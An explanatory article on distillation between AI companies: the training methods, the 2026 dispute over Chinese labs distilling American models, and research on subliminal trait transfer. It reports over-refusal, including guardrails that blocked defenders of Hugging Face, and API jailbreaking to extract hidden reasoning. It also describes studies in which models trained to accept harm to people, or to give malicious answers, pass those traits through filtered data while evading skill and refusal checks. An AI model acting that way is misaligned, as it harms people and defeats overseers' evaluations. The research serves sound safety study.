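# Comparing and training AI models on rivals' outputs, and the traits that pass between them

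## How one company's model can learn from another's

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A company can train its own model on text that a competitor's model wrote, or on scores that a competitor's model gave. This may make the company's model more skilful, but the model may also pick up the other's style, habits of refusing requests, or way of weighing competing considerations. The company may not have wanted these traits and may not notice them.

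### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, credits this stage with a model's language use, world knowledge and broad reasoning. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning repeats this training on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers, until the model answers that way itself.

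In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a sum, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. A letter of condolence has no result to check, so developers often use a reward model, which is a second model trained on comparisons of answers to predict which answer will be preferred.

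In practice, developers combine these steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 100,000 worked solutions written by an earlier DeepSeek model, ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and had the resulting model write a large batch of new answers. It kept the good ones, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning, partly using reward models. Much of the example text in modern training recipes therefore already comes from a model, and a developer could easily use another company's model to write it.

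### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or scores of another, the teacher. The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. They argued that a teacher's output contains more than its answer. An image classifier that correctly labels a photo as a BMW also gives it a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student can learn from these probabilities how the teacher generalises, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

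In one of their experiments, they trained a small network to match a large network's probabilities on handwritten digits, leaving out every image of a 3. The small network still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After the researchers corrected one number, its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about threes from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

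Labs often distil their own models, mostly to save money. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says frontier labs routinely distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* describes a tool that lets customers train a small model on a large Gemini model's answers and on its "raw thoughts", the reasoning it writes before answering. Labs also use distillation to combine models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding and then, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distilled more than ten of them into one model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as variations on this approach. Distillation can take much less computing time than reinforcement learning. In figures from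 Alibaba's Qwen team that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a competition mathematics test from 55% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation in which a teacher model scored the student's own text raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

The teacher and the student can have different owners. Hinton and colleagues credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version of the method. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied it to translation, where the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. In March 2023, for *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford bought 52,000 question-and-answer examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500 and fine-tuned Meta's small LLaMA model on them for under $100 more. In a blind comparison by five of the authors,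 Alpaca beat its teacher 90 times and lost 89. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models. Later that month, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, did something similar for *Vicuna* (2023) with about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The practice has since moved from chat answers to reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 samples, and these students did better than small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts. The newest target is agent work, in which a model uses tools and writes code over many steps. Anthropic says three Chinese labs harvested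 Claude's outputs mainly for this purpose.

### Four routes from a rival's model to one's own

Suppose company A is training a model, and its rival, company B, has a better one. In one prompt, a user says that a new clinic's form asks for "current medications and dosage". They take a small white pill for blood pressure and don't know what to put.

The simplest thing A can do is put the question to B's model, save the reply and fine-tune on it. Say the reply tells the user to copy the name and strength from the pharmacy label, and to ring the pharmacist if the label has gone. The student sees the question followed by that reply, word for word, and training makes each token of the reply more probable. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

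$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of B's reply, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, $T$ is the reply's length, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to that token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the whole reply. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects the student where it would have written something else. LMSYS counted only the chatbot's side of each conversation, as is usual, because the aim is to reproduce the replies and not the users' messages.

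This method needs only text, so any customer of B's chatbot could use it. But the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If A's model, on its own, tends to start by guessing which drug the pill is, and B's model never does, then none of B's replies will show how to recover from that start. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions a beginner will seldom reach.

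On-policy distillation turns the arrangement round: the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each token of it. A's model answers the question about the form. B's model then runs over that answer and, at each token, supplies the probability that it would have given to the same token in the same place. The student sees its own words with a number attached to each. B's model writes nothing. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's:

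$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The new symbol $q$ is the teacher's probability, $y_{<t}$ is now text that the student wrote, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens the student might write next. If the student names a drug with probability 0.4 and the teacher would name it with probability 0.02, the difference of the logarithms is about 3, and the update makes that token less likely. If the teacher's probability were 0.8, the difference would be about −0.7, and the update would make the token more likely.

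The penalties can be quite precise. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began each mistake in the reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed from everything before it.

The two losses also have different effects when the student is too small to copy its teacher fully. Training on the teacher's text minimises the *forward* KL divergence, which penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. The reverse version penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, so the student learns the teacher's main habits and ignores the rare ones. *MiniLLM* (2023) calls this mode-seeking. If the teacher is a rival's model, the reverse version is therefore likely to pass on its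 dominant habits. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tried both versions and found that the reverse one gave less varied output, often of higher quality, but that the better choice depended on the task.

The second route is harder to use between companies because it needs the teacher's probabilities. A rival that sells only text doesn't provide them, though anyone can compute them if the rival publishes its model's weights. Different companies' models also split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. Tang and Yen (2026) dealt with this in *Imprinting* by using an estimator that works across two vocabularies, which let a Qwen model score text from IBM's Granite model.

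B's model can also serve as a judge, a model that grades or compares other models' answers. A's model writes, say, eight replies to the question about the form. A sends each to B's model with a rubric (does the reply tell the user where to find the dose? does it avoid guessing the drug?) and gets back a score out of ten. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The student is trained on one number per reply and none of the judge's wording, so it gets much less information than on the first two routes. But A can collect the judge's verdicts on thousands of pairs of replies and train a reward model on them, which can then keep scoring A's model according to the judge's preferences without further calls to B's model.

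A model can judge another's outputs only to evaluate them. LMSYS had GPT-4 score Vicuna and ChatGPT on 80 questions, and Vicuna got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS used the scores to describe Vicuna, but it could also have used them as rewards in training.

On the fourth route, B's model can influence the student without the student seeing any of its words. A puts the question to both models and compares their replies. B's model tells the user to read the label, while A's model says it can't give medical advice. A's staff decide that the refusal was silly, so they write new examples of helpful replies to questions about forms, or add a line to the rubric that marks such refusals down. The student is then trained on the new examples or gets lower marks for refusing. A program can also do the comparing. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026)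 describes a method called ROPD that compares a teacher's reply with a student's, uses the differences to derive criteria for that prompt, and rewards the student for meeting them.

### Capability and trait

B's reply about the form reflects some knowledge of what a clinic means by "dosage". That knowledge is part of the model's capability, which is what it can do and can be measured by a test with right answers. The rest of the reply reflects traits, which are stable tendencies in how a model behaves. Three kinds matter most here. Style is the manner of a reply, such as its length, its layout and how sure it sounds. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers, like those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, were shorter than ChatGPT's. Refusal is a model's habit of declining certain requests, and declining harmless ones, as A's model did, is called over-refusal. A value here is what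 a model prioritizes when two considerations conflict, such as whether it leaves a box on the form blank or fills it with a plausible guess.

These can be hard to tell apart. A refusal to discuss pills might come from general caution, which is a value, or from a stock phrase in the training text, which is closer to style. But measurements can still distinguish them. Tang and Yen used just 22 short scenarios to train a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in return for getting a job done. In a test where the model runs an operation and must choose between its objective and someone's safety, it avoided the harm in 25% of cases, down from 51% before the training. Its score on a broad knowledge exam went from 74.2% to 74.0%, and it complied with harmful requests about as rarely as before. A company that checked this model as a prospective teacher only for skill and refusals would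 have found nothing wrong.

Reading the teacher's text may not reveal which traits the student will pick up. Researchers have found cases of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. The trait that transfers most easily also may not be the one the company wants. Thinking Machines Lab, citing earlier experiments, warns that a student trained on a teacher's text can learn the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

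## Three views of learning from a rival's model

Developers' terms of service have long barred customers from using a model's outputs to build competing models, but for years developers hardly enforced this rule. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone may download its weights) that came close to the best American models. US officials threatened sanctions, and much of the American AI industry took a side.

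The dispute is mostly about whether a company may stop others from training on its model's outputs. Some safety researchers think permission is irrelevant, because a student model picks up the same traits from its teacher with or without it.

### The developers who forbid it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google object to competitors distilling their models without permission, but not to distillation in general. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate, and Google sells it as a service.

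One reason is money, since a company at the frontier pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, while a competitor that trains on the finished model's answers pays only for the queries. Anthropic says such a competitor can gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. In its February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, quoted in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, argue that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into one near the frontier. If so, distillation could explain a small part of what a Chinese model can do, but a good part of its lead over American open models.

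The developers also worry about safety. If a lab trains a student on millions of Claude's answers to programming problems, the student may learn to program well, including in ways that help a hacker, without seeing Claude refuse a request. The student also lacks the separate systems that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of Claude. Anthropic concludes that such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". If the lab then publishes the weights, no one can withdraw access or repair the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this point about open-weight models generally. As an example from biology, he wrote in a July post for Anthropic that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while mounting a defence would take years even if all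 went well.

An article in Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safety training. But Anthropic's February post reports no safety tests of the three Chinese labs' models, so its claim about those models' safeguards is a prediction.

The developers talk mostly about China when they address the US government. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power of Chinese labs. A lab that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of computing that Anthropic has already paid for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as part of a Chinese effort to make up for the shortage of chips. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs have relied heavily on American models, so observers are wrong to conclude from the labs' quick progress that the chip controls have failed. Distilling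 on this scale also takes many chips, which Anthropic regards as a further reason to keep the controls.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and is a prominent defender of distillation, accepts part of this. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that a lab short of chips can get more computing power by querying a rival's model. This is also far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

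Google has acted on the same worries. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood named Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the firms that had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks, by which he meant distillation that breaks the firms' terms. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic working together against such attacks. Lambert suspects that Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning traces because it feared distillation.

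These companies sell access to closed models, so they stand to gain from rules that burden open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic denies wanting a ban on open-weight models. In his post, Amodei asks for controls on chips, an end to "industrial-scale distillation", and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

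### The defenders

In July 2026 Microsoft led an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, against restrictions on open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 and was surprised that they also defended distillation, as part of a "long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". But in the text on Microsoft's site, they call "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern, without saying which efforts they mean. That may be why Google and OpenAI could sign too, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports they did, although Anthropic did not.

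Lambert judges distillation by how a lab gets the data. In a June post on X, Lambert (2026) complained that labs say "distillation" when they mean jailbreaking the API, the interface through which customers' programs query a model. A lab does this by tricking the model into revealing something its developer hides, such as its reasoning traces. Lambert wants this stopped. But in *The distillation panic*, a May essay in Interconnects, he argued that if officials come to think of distillation itself as theft, they will mostly hurt people who do it openly. For example, the Olmo models, which he helped build at the research institute Ai2, learned from both open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open ones. He thinks most startups and smaller research groups have distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. A vague law could frighten these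 groups out of the field, while Chinese labs would probably carry on.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made a similar distinction before a Senate committee in April, calling distillation "not inherently nefarious" (Toner, 2026). She said that academics commonly use major companies' models in this way and that the practice is largely seen as legitimate, within limits. Researchers also worry about losing models that distillation may have helped to produce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can take them apart and modify them.

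Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks the bans have already backfired. American makers of open-weight models have to follow the frontier labs' terms, so they can't learn from Claude or GPT directly. Chinese labs do so anyway and publish the resulting models, which the Americans then learn from. His example is Thinking Machines Lab, which relied on Chinese models to start its reinforcement learning. He argues that the bans hold back only the companies that obey them and make those companies dependent on China.

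He and Lambert also respond to the safety argument. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the company's security staff asked leading American models to help analyse the attack. The models' guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, and the staff used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it isn't evidence about pandemic viruses, where Amodei expects defenders to be slow even with the best tools.

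In China, defenders make the argument about incumbents more bluntly. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. The state-run Global Times quoted him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), after Anthropic had accused Alibaba too.

The defenders also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run models, and its own models depend on distillation. The first 25 signatories of the July letter included Meta and Mistral, which have released open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. In *Interconnects*, Lambert lists a "vibrant and diverse" open-model ecosystem among his professional goals since leaving Ai2.

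### How much a lab gains

Many defenders think that the developers exaggerate what distillation is worth. In a February essay, Lambert called the benefits "jagged". A lab with no training set-up for a skill can improve a lot by copying a model that is good at it. In other cases, a student gets worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and no one quite knows why. Lambert thought DeepSeek's reported use of Claude was too small to matter. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he considered enough to improve a model meaningfully. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, by comparison, had 20 billion. He also conceded that the labs may have used Claude and other American models much more than anyone had tracked.

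By July Lambert was more sceptical. In the podcast *Open models recap*, he and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect argued that the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a rival's answers prepares a model for this stage but can't replace it. The strongest model also isn't necessarily the best teacher. Lambert said that the best open set of reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, by then an old model, and that many people had tried and failed to make a better set with newer models. He didn't know whether he could use Claude's reasoning traces to make an Olmo model smarter, even if someone gave them to him.

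He also regards Kimi K3 as evidence, writing in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot denies the practice altogether, according to TechRadar. K3 shows that Moonshot is very good at building models, but someone would have to train it again without any help from Claude to find out how good it would have been.

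Thompson, though an ally, disagrees with Lambert here. He thinks distillation has become more valuable with reinforcement learning, because a lab can use a frontier model as the teacher and doesn't have to build its own training environments. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that paying a rival's best model to grade them all would be prohibitively expensive and slow. This is a good objection to grading every attempt that way, but it is weaker against a lab that buys grades for a sample of answers and trains its own reward model on them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which would work for either approach, though Lambert doubts that DeepSeek was using the grades in a live training run.

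The two men may also disagree less than they seem to. Lambert allows that a few samples from a rival in some niche can help a lab start producing its own data and gain it "a few months" there. He puts the gap between the best Chinese and American models at perhaps three to five months. Gaining a few months in an important niche, such as coding agents, would be worth a lot commercially. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, so he seems to have thought that abstaining would hold the company back.

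The public evidence doesn't establish how large the gain is. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

### The charge of inconsistency

The defenders' most popular argument is about how AI companies built their own models, and it applies whatever the size of the gain. The companies copied text from the open internet, mostly without asking, and they say in court that this was fair use. Thompson asks who is wronged when someone else then learns from the model. David Rosenthal makes a legal version of the argument on DSHR's Blog (2026), writing that companies that crawled other people's websites are badly placed to argue that "crawling" their own servers is illegal.

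They also copy one another. During the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil other AI companies. The lawyer asked whether that was a yes, and Musk said, "Partly." xAI is also on Mahmood's list of companies that have accused Chinese firms of distilling their technology.

Anthropic's February post describes fake accounts, resold access and labs in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. This suggests one reply, that a company can believe anyone may learn from public text and still object to being deceived. But this justifies only part of the ban, because the terms also forbid a customer who pays full price under its own name from training a competing model on the answers. To defend that part, a developer has to explain why its outputs deserve more protection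 than the text its model learned from. TechRadar reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, threatening sanctions over covert distillation by Chinese firms, wrote on X that "open source is not open season on American IP". This assumes that the answers are the developer's property, which the critics dispute.

A better reply is that the safety and export arguments don't depend on property rights. If a distilled model would help someone make a pathogen, it would do so no matter how the teacher model got its training data. The charge of inconsistency is a strong answer to the complaint about free-riding, but it doesn't answer these arguments.

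It also does nothing for the writers whose text the companies used. If scraping their work was wrong, a second company copying the result doesn't make it right. Thompson openly accepts that writers would lose their claim. He proposes a US law that would declare the collection of training data fair use and, in return, bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies.

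### The researchers who ask where a model came from

Developers and defenders argue mainly about who gets a capability and at what price. The third view concerns the traits that come with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model could pick up a teacher's preference, or its tendency to misbehave, from data as simple as lists of numbers. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour.

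A company that buys a large set of another model's answers to train its own model will probably delete the wrong ones, and perhaps the rude ones and the refusals. A trait present only in a pattern that no reader would notice will survive this filtering. The company can test the model it trains, but only for traits it thinks to test for. If it knows which model wrote the answers, it can start by examining that model or asking what others have found wrong with it.

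Tang and Yen tried this under conditions closer to ordinary practice. They had already trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people. They trained another to avoid such risks and had both answer the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. A company filtering for correct, harmless answers would have had no reason to prefer one teacher to the other. Yet small models trained from three other starting models, including IBM's Granite, became more willing to accept harm after training on one set of answers than on the other.

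Tang and Yen tried two obvious remedies, but neither removed the difference between the students. They had other models paraphrase the answers before training, and they gave some students safety training afterwards, using pairs of better and worse replies. The safety training made one student, Qwen2.5-7B, more careful whichever teacher it had, but the model still avoided harm in only 39% of test cases if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, compared with 52% if it had learned from the unaltered one.

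All of this applies whether or not the teacher's owner objected, because a licence determines whether a company may use the answers but doesn't change what the student learns from them. A customer who distils Gemini with Google's own tool therefore has as much reason to ask about the teacher as a lab that used fake accounts.

A model can also be linked to a rival's through intermediate steps that are easy to miss. Lambert describes a developer that uses a GPT model to write examples, trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text, runs that model over many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. He asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. Under the terms of service, the answer depends on definitions, while under the third view it depends on whether any trait passed through all those steps.

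This view raises problems for both of the others. The developers say that distillation leaves safeguards behind, but Tang and Yen's cautious teacher made its students more cautious. The defenders say that the gains in skill are small, but traits may pass separately from skill. Brand himself says that a model "picks up its manners" during fine-tuning on examples, which is why some models introduce themselves as Claude, and that strong abilities come later, in reinforcement learning. If he is right, training on a rival's answers could change a model's character considerably while adding little to its ability.

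The evidence for this argument is limited. In the Nature paper, the effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behaved alike. On that result alone, a lab that trained its own base model on Claude's answers would have little reason to worry about hidden traits. The traits were also simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, and the researchers say the mechanism is unclear, according to Nature Asia. Tang and Yen report transfer between model families, but from teachers they had deliberately pushed in opposite directions. When they used a Mistral model as the teacher, the effect was weaker, and a Granite student showed hardly any.

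The researchers' interests are mixed. Cloud and Le did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, another author worked at Anthropic, and Cloud has since joined the company, as Hughes notes. Anthropic might gain if customers came to distrust models of unknown origin. But the finding applies most clearly to companies that distil their own models, which Anthropic says is routine at frontier labs. Tang and Yen work at a university in Taiwan and have no obvious commercial stake.

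### Where the views part

How widely the third view applies depends on whether traits cross between model families. If traits pass only between models that share a base model, the third view is mainly a warning to companies about distilling their own models, and training on a rival's text is safer than it seems. If traits cross easily between families, every company that has trained on ChatGPT's or Claude's answers, with or without permission, has reason to check its models for inherited traits.

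The developers' safety argument also depends on whether safeguards survive when a student model learns from another model's outputs. The student might pick up the other model's habit of refusing along with its other habits, but it could not pick up the monitoring around that model. It might also learn to refuse harmless requests without learning the refusals that matter. Anthropic's prediction could therefore be right about some safeguards and wrong about others.

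Thompson and Lambert disagree about how much skill a student can gain from a rival model's scores, but the answer might be different for traits. Tang and Yen found that a teacher's disposition also reached students through on-policy distillation. In that method the teacher scores every token, while a judge usually gives one score for a whole answer. If one score is enough to pass on traits, a company's model could acquire a rival model's values without training on any text the rival wrote.

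A rule about a model's ancestry, whether for safety or enforcement, is hard to apply unless someone can identify that ancestry. Developers can check their own records of who queried a model, but an outsider usually has only the finished student model. The outsider has to judge whether a familiar phrase, or the model calling itself by another model's name, came from direct copying or from text that was already widespread online.

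The line between evaluating a rival's model and training on its outputs is also unclear. Semafor reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the company looks for users who score its model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Honest testers also score responses, and scores like those LMSYS collected for Vicuna can be used for either evaluation or training.

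People also disagree about whether bans can work. Thompson thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop, because distilling a model is just querying it. Brockman calls stopping it "ultimately" a technical question and says OpenAI has systems in place to do so. They may have different distillers in mind. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sending near-identical prompts are much easier to spot than one customer who saves a few thousand good answers.

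## How a trait can travel in text that never mentions it

The clearest evidence that a trait can survive filtering comes from Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation. It told the model that it loved owls, thought about them all the time and should let this love show in its answers. The researchers asked this model, the teacher, to continue short lists of random numbers, and a program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining replies. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the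 owl prompt, to check that number lists in general don't have this effect.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with Cloud and colleagues' own code. They had each teacher write 30,000 replies and used 10,000 of them for training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a large effect with the same amount of data. They made Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B favour cats, then asked its students Cloud and colleagues' fifty questions about favourite animals. The original model named the cat in 2.0% of its answers, and the students named it in 67.7% on average, though the six training runs varied a lot.

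The numbers don't seem to carry the trait through a simple code, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Cloud and colleagues had other language models inspect the numbers for such a code, and they found none. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, which would be odd if the teacher were just using certain numbers more often.

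Cloud and colleagues also had teachers write computer code and reasoning traces instead of numbers, and these passed on traits too. Blank and colleagues repeated the code version after removing every sample that contained the word "cat" and having another model look for subtler references. The preference for cats still passed to the students. It also passed, more weakly, from a teacher that had acquired it through fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers instead of from a system prompt. After nine passes over that teacher's numbers, students named the cat 19.2% of the time.

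Cloud and colleagues found that harmful traits can transfer too. When they used a misaligned teacher, one disposed to give malicious answers, its students also became misaligned. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make the teacher malicious and had it write only number sequences. Its student gave malicious answers to 29.55% of test questions.

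The effect largely vanished when the teacher and student started from different models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that Cloud and colleagues couldn't pass a love of owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with cats. When Ai2's OLMo wrote the numbers, the Qwen student named the cat 1.2% of the time, slightly less than before training. Qwen models of four other sizes didn't pick up the preference from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher either. The numbers seem to pass on a preference only to a model that is nearly identical to the one that wrote them.

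### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$, and that acquiring its trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Take any input $x$, which needn't have anything to do with the trait. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output on it, treated for simplicity as a single number, and let $g$ be the gradient of that output, which lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small shifts, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about

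$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)-f(x;\theta_0)\approx g\cdot\Delta$$

Training the student on the teacher's output means shrinking this gap. If the loss is half the gap squared, one training step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by

$$\delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$$

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply its movement by the teacher's:

$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ge 0$$

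A square can't be negative, so the step can't move the student's weights against the direction of the teacher's change. At worst, the teacher's change doesn't affect the output on $x$, and the student's weights stay the same.

The student can move toward the teacher without making the same change, as a model with only two weights shows. Say the teacher's shift is (0.1, 0), the unrelated input has gradient (1, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The teacher's output is then 0.1 higher than the student's, and the student moves by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2), or (0.01, 0.02). Its first weight has moved a tenth as far as the teacher's did, but its second weight has also changed, while the teacher's stayed the same.

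If the trait depends only on the first weight, it lies along (1, 0) and rises by 0.01. In a model where it lies along (1, −1), the change in the second weight lowers it, and it falls by 0.01 overall. The teacher's shift raised the trait by 0.1 in both models. So a student can move towards its teacher and still end up with less of a trait that the teacher gained. The theorem rules this out only for what the teacher was trained on. If the teacher's shift came from one small training step on some loss, a small enough step by the student can't make that loss worse.

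Training on more inputs can bring the student's movement in line with the teacher's. A second input with gradient (1, −2) would move the student by (0.01, −0.02). Together, the two inputs move it by (0.02, 0), which is exactly the teacher's direction, and the trait rises in both models.

This argument fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters. The gap between their outputs then mostly reflects other differences between the two models, and the student's gradient differs from the teacher's. The formula no longer contains a square, so the guarantee no longer holds.

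The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) checked whether the pull towards the teacher lasts, using another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. It resembles Hinton's handwritten-digit experiment, but the student has much less to learn from. A small image classifier has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights and is trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, these students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%.

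Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each training step with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. The overlap was therefore responsible for nearly all of the student's learning of digit recognition. This isn't much of a remedy, because one has to know the trait to remove it.

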